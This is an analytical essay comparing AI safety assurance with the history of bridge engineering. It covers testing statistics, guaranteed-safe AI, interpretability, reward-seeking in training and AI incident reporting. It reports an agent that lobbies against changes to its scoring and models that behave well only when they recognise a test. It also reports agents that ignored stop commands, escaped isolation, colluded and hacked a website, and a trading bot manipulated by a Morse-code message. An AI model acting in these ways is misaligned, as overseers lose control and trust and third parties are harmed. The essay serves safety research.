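Statistics put a limit on what even a perfectly representative test can prove. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

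(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is true only in a loose sense of "probably". A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the result supports an upper bound of about three failures per million miles. Lowering that bound to one would take three million miles without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

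The amount of testing required becomes impractical for rare disasters. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with the same confidence, that its autonomous car does no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take 30 years to cover that distance. If the developer changed the software in the meantime, the earlier miles would strictly be evidence only about the old version.

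Developers can run far more trials in simulation than on the road, but the trials may not be independent. Suppose a developer rewords each of 1,000 test questions 1,000 times. If a system that handles one version of a question nearly always handles the others, the million trials give about as much information as 1,000 would. The upper bound on the failure rate is then three per thousand questions, not three per million.

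Backup systems can reduce the amount of testing needed. A developer can check that a sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000 with a few thousand trials. If a camera and a radar each have that miss rate, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if one in a hundred of the camera's misses happens in weather that also stops the radar from detecting obstacles, both miss at least one obstacle in 100,000. The developer therefore has to know why the sensors fail before multiplying their miss rates.

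### Three parts of a guarantee

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what the designers are unsure about. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or a checkable bound on the chance that it fails to. The proof or bound has to cover every relevant effect that the world model allows.

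A hospital robot gives a simple example. The robot travels at up to 2 metres per second, detects a person 1.5 metres away, takes 0.1 seconds to react and slows down by at least 2 metres per second every second. From a speed v, its stopping distance is

d = 0.1v + v²/4

At full speed the stopping distance is 1.2 metres, so the robot stops in time. The distance rises with speed, so the same calculation also covers every lower speed. Trial runs, however many, could not cover all those speeds without some reasoning about the speeds in between.

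| Part | In the robot example | Nearest equivalent for a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Grip of the floor, range of the sensor, reaction time | Weight of trains, wind pressure, strength of the iron |
| Safety specification | The robot stops before it reaches a person | No part carries more than its permitted stress |
| Verifier | The stopping-distance formula | The truss calculation |

But on a wet floor the robot might slow down only half as fast. Its stopping distance from full speed would then be 2.2 metres, and it could hit someone even though the proof contains no mistake. A bridge designer could make the same kind of error by calculating every force correctly from too low a wind pressure, like the one Airy suggested to Bouch.

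The robot's model also assumes that people stand still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the proof to hold for everything a person might do, so that nobody has to predict human behaviour. If people may walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, its top speed has to fall to just under 1.2 metres per second on a dry floor. Whipple did much the same when he sized each diagonal for the worst position of the train. This approach makes the robot slower or the bridge heavier, and for an AI system that talks to millions of people, a rule that covers everything they might do could leave the system unable to do much.

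If the model might be wrong, the guarantee has to allow for this. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. A proof that the system is safe according to the model then guarantees safety over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million and one step a second, the guarantee is about 92 per cent for a day and 35 per cent for twelve days. The true figure could be much better, since a mistake in the model need not cause harm. But somebody has to justify the value of ε, and if they do so by checking the model's predictions, they face the limits of testing again. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that ε is below one in a million takes about three million independent checks without an error.

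The model is still useful. Many AI systems can share one model of a hospital floor, so the work of checking it is shared too, and being tested doesn't change how the floor behaves. A regulator can also dispute a written assumption about grip more easily than one implicit in a neural network. The system can monitor its own assumptions and slow down if the wheels begin to slip.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* shows what a proof about a more advanced agent might look like. In its simulation, an agent runs a car factory and earns two points for each petrol car and one for each electric car. After six steps, the people decide they want electric cars and try to change the scoring. An ordinary agent spends some of its resources on lobbying to delay the change, because petrol cars earn it more points. With enough lobbying power, it prevents the change for the whole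 simulation.

The paper proposes compensating the agent whenever the scoring changes. If the agent expected 200 points under the old rules and expects 100 under the new ones, it gets a credit of 100, so it gains nothing by delaying the change. In the simulation, the compensated agent never lobbies. The proofs are general, but they hold only under certain conditions, such as that the input terminal works properly and is suitably isolated. The paper also lists remaining dangers, such as the agent taking the terminal apart for spare parts.

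The safety specification may be the hardest part to write. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Bridge engineers had an easier task because people agreed on whether a bridge had fallen down. An AI developer could use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a powerful system might then find ways to prevent complaints while still doing harm.

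Critics can reasonably object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety argument rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. The first reply is convincing. The second is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and a guarantee has to cover every plan, so predictions good enough for the attacker may not be good enough for the guarantee.

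### Alchemy and steam engines

Others doubt that theory has to come first. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) describes a speech Ali Rahimi gave at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017, when he and Benjamin Recht received an award for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because it relied on tricks that worked well but nobody properly understood.

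The comparison angered Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks. He replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He thought a demand for theory had already done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good solution, even though the networks often worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

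LeCun's history supports building things before anyone understands them, but it offers little evidence about when they are safe to rely on. Early steam boilers exploded and killed people, while a bad telescope only blurred the moon. Iron trusses don't fit his pattern of practice before theory very well, because Whipple had published a workable theory before most of the railroad trusses that fell in Vose's decade were built.

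LeCun's position is also more compatible with guaranteed safety than it first appears. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require anyone to understand the neural network itself. A developer could train it by trial and error, as LeCun wants, and let the verifier reject any action it can't show to be safe. The developer would then need the theory to check the system's actions, but not to build the system.

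In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from, rather than a complete theory, and wrote that "math for math's sake won't help". In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that they used "rigour" mainly to mean better experiments. They wanted researchers to change one thing at a time and find out why a method worked, instead of trying things until a benchmark score improved.

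The speech gave good examples of how fragile the methods were. Changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers could lead the same training procedure to a very different solution. An ordinary software bug caused another failure, which the speech presented as a weakness of the method. A new rounding rule had ruined a training run, and a colleague later found that it had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Finding the bug took a specific investigation, not a general theory. Fairbairn's tests on model tubes were rigorous in the same way, since he could turn one tube upside down and see what changed.

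The computer scientist Michael Jordan compared AI development to early bridge building in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *We call them "AI", but that confuses and distracts us*. People put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, he wrote, and some fell in unforeseen ways. He thought society was now building large systems of machines and people in the same way, without an engineering discipline to guide the work.

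His main example was an ultrasound scan of his unborn child that showed white spots around the heart. A doctor took them as a sign of Down syndrome and put the risk at one in twenty. Jordan found that the figure came from a British study done ten years earlier with a lower-resolution scanner, and he suspected that the spots on the newer one were only noise. The statistics may have been sound for the old scanner, but nobody had checked whether they applied to the new one.

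AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) summarises the essay as a call for less hype and a human-centred engineering discipline. Such a discipline includes theory, training, standards and people who notice when a number no longer applies. This broader view fits the record of iron bridges better than the claim that theory alone made them safe, because many bad designs came from people who could have looked up the right method.

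Cryptography may be a better precedent than bridges for what theory can do against an intelligent opponent. Windows on Theory compares cryptography before Claude Shannon's work and the Diffie–Hellman key exchange to alchemy. Modern cryptographers often prove that breaking a system would require solving a particular mathematical problem. Such a proof covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, which testing can't do, but the system's security still depends on the problem being hard and the attacker having no other way in. Cryptographers can also define a successful attack exactly, which nobody can yet do for harmful advice.

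### The state of theory in late 2026

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, is one route to a theory of AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention it as an alternative to a separate world model, because if people could read a network, they might be able to prove things about its behaviour directly. They expect this to be harder than using a world model in many cases, because a program that plays chess well is more complicated than the rules of chess.

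The large laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining how neural networks work. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable parts, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

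Anthropic's reasons for the change are practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read the written reasoning may catch less. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses, but Lindsey says the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Using them is closer to bridge inspection than to structural theory, because they may catch a problem but do not bound how often problems occur.

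Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. Their best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that they misread much of this evidence. In the last layer of an early image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with its size and training data unchanged.

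Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, it removes a large obstacle. But knowing what each neuron responds to is still not enough to predict what the network will do, just as knowing the purpose of every bar in a truss is not enough to predict how much load will break it.

A different line of research studies how training shapes behaviour. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Researchers worry that models will learn to pursue the score instead of the task their developers intended. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes this more likely.

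A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each success makes a strategy 1.1 times as common, and training consists of 100 successes spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has ten successes and becomes 2.6 times as common. Seeking a high score works on all ten kinds, so it has 100 successes and becomes nearly 14,000 times as common. If score-seeking started out a thousand times rarer than the trick, it would still end up about five times as common. With only one kind of task, both would have 100 successes and score-seeking would stay a thousand times rarer.

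Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, replaces this kind of reasoning with a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. The paper tests it on real training runs as well. The framework is much closer to Whipple's work on trusses, because it is meant to explain where the pressure comes from as well as record the result.

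Experiments on actual models have so far given mixed results. Apollo and OpenAI taught versions of one OpenAI model that their grader rewarded one thing while their users wanted another, and found that versions with more reinforcement learning more often chose what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not refute the original result. Olmo may have had too little training, or too little variety in it, for the effect to appear. A good theory should let us predict how much training and variety the effect requires.

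Other recent results resemble the column formulas of the nineteenth century. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight language models and seven training methods. A single direction of change in the models' parameters accounted for over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning, and the change grew steadily enough for the researchers to extrapolate from early in training. This helps predict the finished model's ability, but it does not show whether the model will be safe.

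*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) starts from theory instead. It predicts that training moves in steps from simple strategies that do badly to complicated ones that do well. The researchers confirmed this in a gridworld, a small simulated grid. Extending the result to a large language model is a far bigger extrapolation than the one Hodgkinson's readers made from solid bars to latticed struts.

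Formal verification works best where people can say exactly what they want. A translated computer program, for example, has to do the same thing as the original, and in 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues cited solved cases for simple programs. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so proof-writing is less of an obstacle. But better proofs don't provide a mathematical definition of harm or an accurate model of human behaviour.

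### How much theory would be enough

For narrow systems, the existing theory may already be enough. The robot needs only school physics and an accurate measurement of the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest similar early targets, such as machines that no one can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that provably will not make certain pathogens. Bridge engineers also got most of their benefit from applying simple theory to every bar.

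A modest theory can also make tests far more efficient. Suppose an autonomous car fails only when it meets a cyclist in fog. If it meets one every 10,000 miles and fails in one of every hundred meetings, it fails about once per million miles. On ordinary roads, a developer would need about three million miles of testing for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A developer who knows that fog and cyclists are a dangerous combination could get the same chance from about 300 simulated meetings. The theory has to identify the right conditions to test, but it doesn't have to prove that the car is safe.

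Neither approach is enough yet for a general AI agent, because no specification covers everything the agent might do and a developer can't list all the dangerous situations in advance. The most promising theory is probably one that predicts how a model will behave before anyone trains it. Researchers could publish a forecast of how often the next model will cheat on its tasks, then compare it with how often the model does cheat. If the forecasts stayed within a factor of two over many models, a developer could add a margin, much as bridge designers did, and require the predicted rate to be at most a tenth of the tolerable rate.

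That margin would be trustworthy only if the models were similar to those already checked and did not hide their cheating from the people counting it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio that includes tests that need few resources as well as ambitious proofs, so even they do not think all other safety work should wait for a complete theory. Their case for strict guarantees is strongest for the first system of a new kind, where developers have no earlier forecasts to judge by and a failure could be too serious to learn from.

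## What a catalogue of AI failures can support

Nobody can yet prove that a general AI agent is safe, so developers have to learn a good deal from systems that go wrong. Several organisations now collect records of AI failures, and two American states have passed laws requiring developers to report the most serious ones. These records can help show how AI systems fail, but they are a poor guide to how often they fail and may give little warning of the worst failures.

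### What the catalogues record

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. It draws mainly on news reports, and by mid-November 2026 its numbering had reached 1,828.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents the database added between May and July 2026. They include 27 scams and impersonations, 25 political fakes and influence campaigns, 19 false citations and similar errors in formal records, 18 problems with robots, cars and other physical systems, and 11 cases of AI agents or AI-assisted hacking. In most of the scams and political fakes, the AI did what its user wanted, so these cases are closer to the misuse of a sound bridge than to a bridge collapse.

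The database had added only 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026, according to Atherton's earlier roundup. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. But these figures partly reflect how hard people looked for incidents. Fourteen of the 25 political incidents come from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed election fakes there and searched back through the local news. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

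The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because software compiles it from news articles. It listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September, or roughly 25 new entries a day. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software applies the term broadly. Of 17 entries from the first two days of December, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings or forecasts, such as Elon Musk's statement that AI could wipe out humanity. A list of bridge failures compiled by the same rule would include Vose's articles about bridges that were still standing.

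Experts also disagree about how serious an incident was. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Ten incidents is a small sample, but an apparent rise in severe incidents could easily come from a change of reviewer.

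The state laws cover far fewer events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
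- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving weapons, crime by an unsupervised model or loss of control.
- The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

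If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also file reports through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The 72 hours can start as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by putting off its conclusion.

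California's reporting form covers the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The form is not required to cover the cause, the remedy or how heavily people were using the model, and an engineer would need all three to learn much from the report.

### From a fatal crash to a remedy

Investigators have traced few AI failures from the event to a remedy. One of the best-documented cases is still the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with a human operator at the wheel to take over if necessary.

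The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious American transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 43 miles an hour, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator was looking at a phone, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was in control.

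Raji and Dobbe (2024) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that Uber had a safeguard against inattentive operators. Managers could review an operator's behaviour afterwards, but they rarely did. The paper gives the official cause as the company's "inadequate safety culture". This simplifies the finding, since the board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors.

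Uber stopped testing on public roads and resumed nine months later with two people in each car and the manufacturer's automatic braking switched on. The board recommended that the federal road-safety regulator make developers submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary. In 2021 the regulator ordered companies to report crashes that involved automated driving.

The main lesson of the Uber crash, that people make poor backups for automatic systems because their attention drifts, was already available. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites a warning about this from 1983. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after the system failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky and the driver did not intervene. In September 2017, six months before the Uber operator made a similar mistake, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Tesla crash partly on drivers' over-reliance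 on automation.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should check their theories of AI safety against real cases. They start from a well-known 2016 list of safety problems that includes "safe exploration", which concerns the harm a system does while learning. A researcher who classified the Uber crash this way might look for a better learning algorithm, but investigators also pointed to managers who didn't check on their staff.

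Their other main example is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. The adviser relied on guidelines and journal articles because privacy laws kept it from using patient records. In 2018 doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after a new drug did well in a trial of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Watson would not have changed its advice because of four cases. But the hospital had abandoned its project by 2017, so this weakness can't explain why the project failed. Raji and Dobbe also picked cases that fitted the problems on the list, so they can't say how often management is to blame.

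*Unsafe at any AUC* looks for lessons in other industries and finds that people usually knew about the hazard before the disaster. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. In response, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. The history of bridges is closely similar, since somebody had often objected to the design.

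However, the paper starts with disasters and works backwards to the faults that preceded them. If nine in ten failed companies had rushed their work, but so had nine in ten successful ones, knowing that a company had rushed would not help predict whether it would fail. A study would also need to include organisations that had the same faults but no disaster.

### Do AI failures teach as bridge collapses did?

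Collapses made later bridges safer only under certain conditions. The table gives a rough judgement of how well AI meets those conditions. Ordinary failures are failures of a single product, such as a crash or a false citation. Catastrophic failures could kill thousands of people or more.

| Condition | Iron bridges | Ordinary AI failures | Catastrophic AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can see the failure | Yes | Often | Possibly too late |
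| Society survives it | Yes | Yes | Not certain |
| Investigators can find the cause | Often, with disputes | Sometimes | Doubtful |
| The next system resembles the last | Mostly | Partly | Probably least of all |
| Somebody knows the exposure | Roughly | Developers do, the public rarely | Too few events to give a rate |
| The lesson binds other builders | Slowly | Rarely | Only if rules exist beforehand |

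A collapsed bridge is easy to notice, and a false legal citation is almost as easy to find, because the judge or the other side can look up the case. But some ordinary failures are invisible to the people they harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a model that chose American patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illness, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. No single patient could have noticed this, and researchers had to compare large numbers of patients to find it.

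Investigators who have an AI model and its logs can run it again with one thing changed, which the engineers who examined the Dee girder could not do. Outsiders often have neither the model nor the logs. In late October 2026, AI agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch's public report does not name the models because Epoch had not verified which ones were involved. A developer who reads the report therefore can't tell whether to look for the fault in its own model.

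Lessons also become outdated faster in AI. The trusses of 1875 were much like those of 1865, but a new AI model can be released within months and behave quite differently. Even a small difference can matter. Boeing told regulators that a control system had worked well on a military tanker, then fitted a version with key differences to the 737 MAX, and two airliners crashed. Lessons about people, such as the need to supervise a car's human operator, will probably stay useful longer than lessons about a particular model.

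The number of failures in a catalogue depends on three things:

reported failures = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures reported

If reports of failures rise by 50 per cent while use triples, and the share of failures that get reported stays the same, each use has become half as likely to fail. At least six of the incidents from May to July involve Waymo's robotaxis, and two involve robotaxis from its smaller rival Zoox. If Waymo's cars had driven fifty times as far as Zoox's, counts of six and two would make Zoox's rate per mile about 17 times higher. Developers know how much their products are used, so they could publish that figure beside their incident counts.

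The remaining condition is that other builders act on the lesson, and false legal citations show how slowly that can happen. The cause is well known, and the remedy is to look up every case before filing. Yet the database has entries for false citations in filings from January 2025 to May 2026, including one from the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A court can punish the lawyers in front of it, but this doesn't make other lawyers check their work. This is much like what happened with unsafe bridge floors, whose remedy was also cheap and easy to understand.

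An owner can act quickly. In November 2026, an autonomous bus hit a stone wall on the first day of a trial in Toyooka, Japan. Nobody was hurt, but the city suspended the service until it knew the cause. Suspending one service does not stop similar buses elsewhere.

California's law is unlikely to spread detailed lessons between developers. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, though officials can pass individual reports to other parts of government. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. Some secrecy is justified because a description of how a model got around its safeguards could help someone do it again. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial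 regulators already use. This would help regulators, but they would still have to warn the other developers.

Better records of ordinary AI failures, and stronger duties to act on those records, could probably achieve a lot. The main difficulty with catastrophic failures is that the first one could do too much harm for us to rely on learning from it.

### When trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth notes that engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth argues that if this process works for AI, we will probably survive. So if AI does kill us, it will probably be because the process failed, and researchers should concentrate on how that could happen.

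Two well-known ways for the loop to fail are that AI could become much more capable so suddenly that the first such system has to be right, and that a system could behave well only to avoid correction. Wentworth thinks simpler problems will make the loop fail more reliably. For example, if a software company pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's screen, they will soon write programs that fail without an error message.

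According to Wentworth, developers do something similar when they train models on human feedback, rewarding the answers people rate highly. This removes the faults people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which raters can see 80, and training removes 90 per cent of those. Eight visible faults and 20 hidden ones remain. The model has 72 per cent fewer faults, but a developer who counts only the visible ones will think it has 90 per cent fewer. The hidden share of the faults has risen from a fifth to almost three quarters.

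In the example, this training still improves the model, and many other methods have the same weakness, so Wentworth overstates the problem by calling it "uniquely terrible". A developer who trained each new model until it stopped repeating the incidents in a catalogue would also be left mostly with faults nobody had recorded.

A developer may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Other harms appear too slowly for a short test to reveal. A laboratory test of leaded petrol would not have shown what decades of exposure did to people. Fairbairn could reproduce years of traffic in months by loading his girder day and night, but nobody can speed up a society's exposure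 to a new technology in the same way.

Wentworth may be right that most of the danger lies in the cases where trial and error fails, but whether researchers should concentrate on those cases also depends on how much their work would reduce the risk. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that trial and error works for AI, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe even then, and a 20 per cent chance that it fails, with a 40 per cent risk. The cases where it fails then contribute 8 percentage points of risk, and the cases where it works contribute 1.6. But if the same effort could either halve the smaller risk or cut the larger one by a twentieth, it would do twice as much good on the smaller one, removing 0.8 points instead of 0.4.

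Trial and error is even harder if a system, unlike a girder, can recognise a test. Models already sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. If a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, only the 300 that the model did not recognise show how it behaves when it does not detect a test. The 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is then about one in 100, instead of the one in 1,000 that 3,000 unrecognised tests would give.

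This is a reason to record incidents as well as to be wary of tests, since behaviour in real use may reveal what a test did not. But incident records are little help if a system behaves well until it has a chance to do something irreversible.

### Near misses and deliberate failures

One reply to Wentworth is that small failures can warn of large ones with the same cause. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends treating near misses as information about the whole system, as the most reliable organisations in dangerous industries do. In February 2026, for example, an AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta and ignored commands to stop. The damage was minor, but an agent that ignores such commands would be much more dangerous if it controlled something important.

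Narayan describes a more serious case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased model. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Many imagined catastrophes involve AI agents escaping isolation and coordinating an attack.

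California's law might not require a report of such an event. If nobody was hurt, only the clause on deception could apply. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to provoke what they did. The state's definition would be more useful if it clearly included escapes that did little damage. The cracked casting on the Dee Bridge was a warning of this kind, and it led to no inquiry.

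The value of near misses depends on how often escapes end in catastrophe. If one in 1,000 does, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the first ten will. If one in five does, the chance is 11 per cent. More capable agents with more access would probably increase the share that end in catastrophe. If a system waited to escape until it was sure to succeed, there might be no near misses at all.

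Developers can also produce failures on purpose, as Fairbairn did with his tubes. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes "chaos engineering", in which operators break parts of a running computer service to see whether the rest keeps working. In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and tries to explain why. AI researchers can also train a hidden fault into a model and ask colleagues to find it. This tests detection methods on a fault with a known cause, so it partly answers Wentworth's worry about hidden problems. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

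The Hugging Face case shows that such tests need better containment than bridge tests did, since the effects of a broken tube stayed within Fairbairn's works. Researchers also need to publish what they find, because California's reporting requirement excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. The exclusion is sensible, since a duty to report every such result might discourage testing, but it keeps some of the best evidence out of the state's records.

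### What would an AI factor of safety be?

A bridge's factor of safety is a ratio of two loads, and AI has no single quantity like load. A model that scores twice as high on a test is not necessarily twice as dangerous, so a rule to stop at a sixth of the dangerous level would mean little.

A margin on the failure rate, such as aiming for a tenth of what society would tolerate, makes more sense. Large internet companies already use something similar, called an error budget. A service that promises to work 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, engineers can delay new features until the service becomes more reliable. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that this works because managers commit to the limit in advance. An error budget suits outages, which are frequent, easy to count and usually reversible, but it would not be a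 sensible way to manage catastrophes.

Any such rate also covers only the failures that somebody thought to count. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, explains that leaving something out of a model does not widen its error bars. Fauriat, who used a language model to write the paper's prose, borrows the example of a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning. After 300 mornings, the turkey could calculate with 95 per cent confidence that its chance of dying on the next one is below 1 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the morning before the holiday is like all the others.

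Bridges did a little better than this suggests. Extra iron could protect a truss from causes its designer had never considered, such as bending at the riveted joints, but only if they added stress to bars with strength to spare. If an unknown effect increased the stress by half, a safety factor of four would fall to 2.7 and the bridge would stand. But a large margin for the weight of trains did not make up for the Tay Bridge's weak sideways bracing, and extra iron in the Quebec Bridge's main ribs would not have made up for its light latticework.

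The closest AI equivalent of extra iron may be a limit on what a system can do. In May 2026 someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok send away $200,000 in digital tokens. A filter for suspicious messages would have helped only if its designer had thought of Morse code or something like it. A firm limit of $1,000 a day on transfers would have kept that day's loss to $1,000, whatever the trick. But the limit also makes the bot less useful, as extra iron made a bridge more expensive.

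Even this margin assumes that the designer knows every way the system can act. The bot could lose money only through transfers, so a cap on transfers would have been enough. OpenAI also limited its agents by isolating them from one another, but they found a way to communicate that it had not intended.
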